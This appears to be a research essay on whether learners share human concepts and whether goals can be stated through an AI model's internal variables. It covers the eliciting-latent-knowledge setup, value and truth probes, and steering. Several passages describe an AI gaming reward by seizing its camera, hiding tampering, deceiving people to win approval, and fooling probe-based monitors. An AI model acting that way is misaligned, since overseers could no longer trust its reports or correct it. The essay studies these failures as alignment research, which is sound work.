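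The match within categories was much weaker. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's representations had the same structure, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most of the models, the correlation between closeness to the category name and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress categories more aggressively than people do. They scored each way of grouping the items by

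I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

where X is the item and C is its group. A lower score means a better balance between few bits and tight groups. The models' groups consistently scored lower than the human categories.

This comparison favours the models, because the distances come from their own representations. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which tries to minimise those same squared distances. For ten groups of equal size, the first term is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, however the groups are formed, so any difference in score comes from the distances. Human categories could therefore score worse even if people compressed just as much according to their own sense of similarity. A fairer test would also score the models' groups using distances that people perceive.

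In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) tested models' similarity judgements directly by having them pick the odd one out of three objects. They collected 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects and found that 66 dimensions predicted the choices well. Many of these were easy to interpret, and the objects fell into clusters like those in human judgements.

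GPT-4 names some colours differently from people. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) gave GPT-4 colours as computer codes and asked it to choose among 15 names. Turquoise was its most common answer for 46 colour chips, compared with 15 in the human data.

All these networks learned from material that people made. A language model reads many sentences that call robins birds and chairs furniture, so it can learn these categories without discovering them in the world. In Shani and colleagues' comparison, Word2Vec and GloVe, two early methods that learn from which words occur near each other, matched human categories about as well as modern language models did. The categories are evidently easy to find in text, but a learner might not find them without it.

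Pictures have a similar problem, because people chose where to point the camera and often labelled the results. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for human-like systems, so they may keep the designs that resemble people.

### Learners with little human input

Better evidence comes from learners that had no human descriptions to copy. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one sends a symbol and the other uses it to identify a colour. The networks invented vocabularies whose balance of accuracy and complexity closely matched that of human languages. The match depended on limiting the networks to separate symbols instead of continuous signals, so this limit can produce efficient categories without human biology. However, two equally efficient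 vocabularies can still divide the colours differently.

AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that simple calculations on the network's activity could recover many of the human chess concepts they tested, which included the balance of pieces and threats to the king. But AlphaZero learned openings by trying a wide range of first moves and then narrowing them down, while human players began with a few and added more over the centuries.

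Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human chess players lack. They searched for patterns in AlphaZero's activity that were more typical of its own games than of human ones, and kept those that helped another network choose moves. Four grandmasters then studied example positions and got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions from the same groups. Four players are a small sample, and they may have improved without learning quite the concept the network used. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts.

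Biological sequences give a learner less help towards human concepts than chess does, because the rules of chess already divide the world into pieces and squares. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a network that learned to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. Few of its individual units matched anything biologists have a name for. Simon and Zou then trained a second network to rewrite each layer's activity as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time.

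| What the researchers examined in each layer | Most that matched a known concept | Known concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2's own units | 46 | 15 |
| Features from the second network | 2,548 | 143 |

The known concepts included binding sites and recurring structural shapes. Other features matched nothing in the databases, and some of these mismatches pointed to missing labels.

Brixi and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for DNA in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Their network learned to predict the next letter of a genome. Some of its features marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Others marked the binding sites of proteins that control genes, or viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

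This is stronger evidence for convergence than any comparison based on text, because people did not write the sequences. The networks and the biologists reached the same variables by different methods. However, the researchers searched thousands of features for matches to a list of known concepts, which reveals little about the features that match nothing. The need for a second network also shows that a concept can be present in a network's activity without being one of the network's own units.

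### How much depends on the observer?

The critic who devised the pixel game, in which two scoring rules led to two ways of dividing the same grid, thinks learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. A learner with a black-and-white camera will never form the concept "blue", even if it watches the same scene as a learner with a colour camera. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would not form a concept of Bulgaria. People can understand the dances honeybees use to report the location of flowers, but only after years of deliberate study. If learners need the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals to share concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis claims little more than that identical learners think alike.

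A related objection is that training data reflects human interests. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures come from instruments that people designed to record what interested them. Adding more such data exposes a network to more of the world, but does not remove this human selection.

Defenders reply that a difference in goals or senses often matters less than it first seems. If both players in the pixel game share one board, each has to predict the other's moves, so the player who cares about top and bottom also needs the concepts of rim and centre. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, learned to speak by using her other senses. Different cultures have used metres, yards and cubits, but all of these units measure distance, which defenders consider a natural abstraction even though the units are conventions.

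They also argue that the hypothesis is mainly about environments. In some systems, such as a gas, any learner that predicts far ahead must either use a few particular variables or have an enormous amount of computing power or data. The task is then to find which other systems have this property. Capable AI systems failing to converge in a suitable environment would count against the hypothesis, but a simple animal such as a tarantula failing to understand a concept like Bulgaria would not.

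This reply narrows the hypothesis but makes it easier to test. Researchers could choose an environment that should, in theory, produce shared concepts, then vary the learners' sensors, goals and computing power one at a time. One proposal is to measure how far a learner's goals must change before its abstractions change substantially. If small changes in goals produced large changes in abstractions, the environment would have little effect on which abstractions the learner forms.

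The answer may also vary by concept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced systems may think in alien ways, wrote that it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the system's own workings, such as "easy to understand". Easiness is not a feature of the environment, so a system that never experiences effort may have no concept of it.

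## Can human values be specified through a learner's concepts?

Whether a learner shares human concepts matters most when people want it to pursue a goal. People state goals in their own *ontology*, the set of variables they use to model the world. A machine that plans with its own model needs the same goal written as a function of that model's variables, which may not match the human ones.

### A goal written over carbon atoms

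Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, works through a goal much simpler than human values: turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose an agent uses Solomonoff induction to predict what its camera will show. Its hypotheses are programs that output the predicted camera signal. That output is the only part of a program whose meaning anyone knows in advance. No general rule identifies which parts of the program's working memory represent diamonds. The programmers could instead reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, but then it could succeed by taking over the camera.

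Programmers who knew chemistry but not nuclear physics might allow only hypotheses in which the world is made of atoms. Each atom would be a record with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. They could then write the goal as a short program that counts the type-6 records whose list contains exactly four entries, all of type 6.

The real world consists of nuclei and electrons that obey quantum mechanics, so the agent would eventually see experimental results that no simple world of classical atoms produces. It can't switch to a quantum model, because its programmers ruled those out. The shortest hypothesis left is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the result to the agent's camera. Under that hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are patterns in the computer's memory and don't count. The agent would try to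 make diamonds in the imagined world outside the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours as a result.

If the programmers allowed quantum hypotheses, they would have to rewrite the goal to fit them. People do this easily, as when they learned that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons. Arbital calls the general task *utility rebinding* and reports no known formula for it. Even the carbon case requires choosing which isotopes count. About 1.1% of natural carbon atoms have seven neutrons instead of six, and roughly one in a trillion has eight. The old goal doesn't settle the choice, because the old model didn't distinguish isotopes.

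A practical agent would run into this problem well before it discovered new physics. It would model a wing as a wing when designing aircraft and as atoms when doing chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds eventually. Any goal defined in terms of the old representation would then have to be connected to the new one.

### What do people's values refer to?

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see, rather than about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care how these things really are. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out.

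A system that learned values from people's reactions could learn the wrong thing. Suppose it shows someone pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that no picture shows. The system might conclude that people want genocides hidden. Learning from people's choices has a similar problem. If nothing a person does can affect certain strangers, the system can't learn from that person's choices how much they value those strangers' happiness.

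The system must identify what each variable in a person's model corresponds to, either in the world or in its own model. Some variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but there are probably no ghosts. Wentworth thinks "tree" is different, because examining one tree gives information about others, and a learner with a very different model could detect this too. In general, though, the system may predict badly if it adopts the person's model, and if it keeps its own, the variables that the person's values depend on may not be defined.

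### Translating or imitating

Even a system that has the relevant knowledge may not report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. A sequence that tampers with the camera can look just as good as one that stops a thief.

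To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's own variables for the diamond and reports their values. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer.

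A preference for short programs seems to favour the translator, which only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's model, while the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translator's length may depend on the predictor, while the simulator's does not. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Predictor's model | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
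|---|---|---|
| Has one variable for the diamond | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tracks molecules | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Has no simple relation to human concepts | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last case, a training process that favours short reporters would choose the one that tells people what they already believe.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They also consider rewarding reporters that rely on early steps of the predictor's computation. A translator can answer once the predictor has inferred that a theft occurs, whereas a simulator must wait for the finished video. This can fail if a robber disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. A bad reporter could stop once it is clear that nobody would notice a theft, and answer that the diamond is safe.

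In the worst case, the best predictor has no variable for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that a system would replace everyday objects with deeper physics, but they can imagine one that forecasts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which some of a system's computation uses nothing that a person would recognise as an abstraction. In 2021 they didn't know whether matching a system's variables to a person's made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

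### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this kind of mismatch. If the natural abstraction hypothesis basically holds, he argues, most human concepts have a faithful translation into a powerful system's model that isn't extremely long, so people can hope to find it and use it to state goals. (The theorem about natural latents guarantees such a translation only when its conditions hold.) If the hypothesis fails badly, the translation might be too long to fit inside the system. Instructions would then have no reliable meaning for the system, and one that wanted to keep "humans" around might replace people with something else that met its own definition. Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable in that case. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

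Yudkowsky had written that an advanced AI system would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In his reply to Wentworth, he expected an AI's concepts to overlap with ours most for things like electrons, less for what one can do with things, and least for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker works. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

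He also worries that current training methods may be unable to make a system pursue a chosen target, even if its model contains a good match for that target. He guesses that this separate worry accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect training to manage this either. One technique he mentioned, retargeting the search, would find the part of a system that searches for plans and give it a new target. That technique needs a translation, so whether one exists matters more for Wentworth.

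Wentworth illustrated what a complete failure of natural abstraction could look like with a system that models the whole world with quantum fields, which might be the shortest model if computation were free. People exist somewhere in its simulation, but it never uses the concept of a person to predict anything. A commenter objected that the system could still answer questions in human terms, so someone could ask it to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth replied that the system's goal would still be defined in its own variables, and that its notions of "company" and "accept" might differ greatly from ours in unfamiliar situations.

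Another commenter said the difference would appear once nobody is there to judge the results. While a person is present, the system can predict their verdict as a physical event, such as a pattern of sound waves. After that, it has to derive "what the person would accept" from something in its model that may have matched the person only under training conditions.

Nobody in the exchange expected a real system to simulate quantum fields, and the computation would be impossible for a physical learner. A further objection is that an alien but limited system couldn't learn from scientific books if it couldn't relate its variables to human ones at all. It would have to rediscover science by experiment, which is slow. If it can learn physics from what people wrote, it can probably also learn what they wrote about their values. A system trained on human text is therefore unlikely to find human concepts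 totally incomprehensible, but it might use them only to predict what people write, and whether it would also plan with them is still an open question.

### Building a model that people can read

Ruthenis hopes to avoid the translation problem by making the model readable from the start. His *Research Agenda* proposes to compress a large and varied dataset into a world-model with no agent attached, and to measure description length in a language that people understand, such as Python. If Python describes the world poorly, the shortest description may begin by defining a better language. Ruthenis argues that this definition would come in small steps, each simple given the ones before. A description that used a neural network instead would be longer, because it would have to list every weight. Understanding the result would be like reading a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

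He divides the work into three problems. In September 2025 he considered the theory well developed for learning an abstraction from many samples of the same structure. He did not yet have a formal account of how to recognise an abstraction when it reappears in different material, as a glider does when it moves to new cells. He had only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into suitable samples.

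A description written in a readable language may still not contain the right concepts. For example, the shortest description of a whole world may not include a concept of diamonds. The plan therefore needs data, such as text, that can be described more briefly with high-level variables.

The essay *an introduction to modular induction*, from December 2025, has a similar aim, but its author doubts that searching over Python programs would make a model much easier to interpret. They are somewhat optimistic that almost any method of building a world-model from separate parts would find physical concepts such as "diamond". One might locate the concept by showing the system three diamonds and checking which parts of the model respond. Abstract concepts such as friendship may not appear in a form that people can match to their own, in which case "defer to the human programmers" probably could not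 be used as a goal.

The essay's attempts to build such a method show that even physical concepts don't easily come out of compression. For unchanging shapes in the Game of Life, it might be enough to store each repeated shape once and refer to it wherever it occurs. Oak trees don't repeat atom by atom, so a second scheme gives each concept a prototype P and allows its instances I₁, I₂, … to differ from it. The cost of a concept is

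K(P) + the sum of K(Iᵢ|P) + cᵢ over all instances

where K(Iᵢ|P) is the length of the shortest program that turns the prototype into the instance, and cᵢ covers details such as its location. The cheapest solution has one concept with one instance, the entire world. A single program that generates everything can share code among all its parts, so dividing it up can only add to the total.

The author then limited the length of each concept and allowed concepts to call simpler ones. This probably fails too, because several short concepts could together form an interpreter that takes the one big program as input. A similar trick defeats attempts to put a time limit on sophistication. The author suggests that the answer may be to discard uninteresting detail rather than compress everything. A commenter instead recommended letting a neural network learn about the world in the usual way, then looking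 for the concept "diamond" inside the network.

### Finding value concepts in language models

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried the commenter's approach with concepts closer to human values. They trained probes to detect ten values, including curiosity, courage and equality, in six open language models. They trained the probes only on abstract descriptions, which GPT-4o had written and scored for relevance, but the probes also detected the matching values in stories and in reasoning about decisions. One example is a story about children who spend hours deciphering a hidden diary, which involves curiosity but never uses the word.

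The researchers also used the probes for steering, adding a direction to a network's activity to change its behaviour. Steering changed how the models judged events and chose between actions, but not how they interpreted the abstract descriptions. The models evidently contain something that links a value's description to its instances. However, that link may come from the human text they learned from, and another language model supplied the labels.

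A direction that changes behaviour in the desired way may still not represent the concept people mean. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the directions for different values. Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. With 20 values, neighbours are 18° apart, so the directions for two values k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

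The table shows how well the order of the similarities in one nine-billion-parameter model matched the order in the theory. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Source of the directions | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's raw activity | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Best method based on differences in activity between contrasting answers | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Best method that optimises the model's output | 0.12 | 0.06 |

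Methods of both kinds steered the model about equally well, so successful steering is weak evidence that a method has found the right concept. The directions that matched the circle better had more sensible side effects, in that steering towards one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened conflicting ones. Even the best match is only moderate, so a goal written with these directions would also include whatever accounts for the mismatch.

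### Does a concept hold in new situations?

A probe can detect a concept in familiar cases but miss it in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in five domains. One domain was ethical, with true statements such as "I told the jury the correct information". They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained in one domain worked well in the other four, but scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to please a user or when the user had asked for false statements.

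A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so the models contain a general direction for truth. But steering along it made the models' answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one domain improved them. The general direction was therefore the best one for detecting truth but not for controlling it, and the models may not use it to produce true answers.

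*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) looked for a more general variable by asking two small language models to play characters such as a fact-checker, a spin doctor and a flatterer. The main direction of variation cleanly separated harmful characters from harmless ones. Probes limited to the three main directions usually transferred better to new datasets than probes that used all of a model's activity. But examples of sycophancy fell into two clusters, and a probe trained on one worked poorly on the other. The models may represent sycophancy in two ways even though people use one word for it, although the choice of characters could also have produced the split.

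The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction that separated ethical from unethical answers. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. After that, the unethical answers scored as ethical along the same direction. A direction for factual answers flipped in the same way.

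This might only mean that the directions tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new factuality direction to examples from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations. The new direction stayed roughly stable for basic science but still flipped for questions about the topic of certain conversations, such as one on whether the model was conscious. Replaying a script that another model had produced had the same effect, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much smaller one. The model may have been playing a role, and the direction may have tracked what was true for that role. A monitor that relied on the direction would have been wrong even though the model's weights never changed.

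Further training can change the meaning too. When Ying and colleagues used probes trained on other kinds of truth to detect sycophantic lies, the score for the largest model was 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after. Abootorabi and colleagues, however, found that larger and newer models matched the circle of values more closely. This is some evidence against the view that concepts become more alien as systems become more capable, though the models they studied all learned from human text.

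Using a concept as a goal is more demanding than using it to monitor a system, because a planner searches for whatever makes the variable representing the concept high. Suppose that 100 of a billion possible plans would protect the diamond in the vault, and that a detector approves all 100 but also one in a million of the rest. The detector would approve about 1,000 bad plans, so a planner that picked an approved plan at random would fail about ten times out of eleven. A stronger planner would also consider more unusual plans, on which the detector has had the least training. The experiments on language models tested detection and steering, but not whether a determined search could find situations that fool the probe.

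### Is "what humans value" a compact variable?

If human values formed a single compact variable, a learner would have a good reason to represent them, and people would need to find only that variable in the learner. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that something like this is true, because treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. On this argument, a system that predicts anything people strongly influence should represent their values fairly explicitly. It should also represent what they would value after more thought, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting students' mistakes.

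People care about far more than their actions can reveal, so an AI system has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx makes this point in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* and argues that human values have a generative structure. If a few basic values generate the many specific ones, a learner could infer many of the specific values from a small sample of them.

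Another commenter thought that humans have no coherent set of values. They said that what people pursue often differs from what they claim to value, and that neither would extend reliably to circumstances far from ordinary life. The first commenter answered that even incoherent ideals help predict people, because people use those ideals to describe themselves.

Both could be right, because a good model of people might contain several compact variables that each help with prediction: what people choose, what they say they want, what they would approve of if asked, and what they would want after reflection. These agree in most everyday cases, so a few examples wouldn't show which one a system had picked. A system that pursued approval could end up deceiving people, much as the human simulator does.

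Description length also limits how much of human values a learner will represent, because representing a distinction that never affects what people say or do saves no bits. Prediction may not settle some questions about values. In an example from Arbital, redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities implies an answer to how much chimpanzees matter. Scientists could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about where to draw the line. A learner could predict each side's arguments accurately without finding a boundary that both would accept.

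Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts is partly about description length. People can easily refer to happiness, pain and control over their own future because they have the mental machinery for these concepts. A learner built differently would have to describe that machinery. One reply was that an observer could learn to predict what an alien species values without sharing any of its inner workings. That seems right, and a system trained on billions of pages by and about people has already had reason to learn much of the description. But an approximate description might be enough to predict people, and a planner could exploit the errors in that description.

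Language models trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes behave badly on unrelated questions too. Some researchers have taken this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, as a sign that the models have a compact variable for good and bad conduct in general, since shifting one such variable would explain why the bad behaviour spreads. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied. Changes inside the models went back and forth during training whether their behaviour improved or worsened, and some of the effect may come from surface features of the training data.

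Even a reliable variable of this kind would cover only a small part of what people value. The axis that Mahadik and Skapars found can distinguish a flatterer from a blunt adviser, but it can't be used to rank two futures in which everyone is honest.
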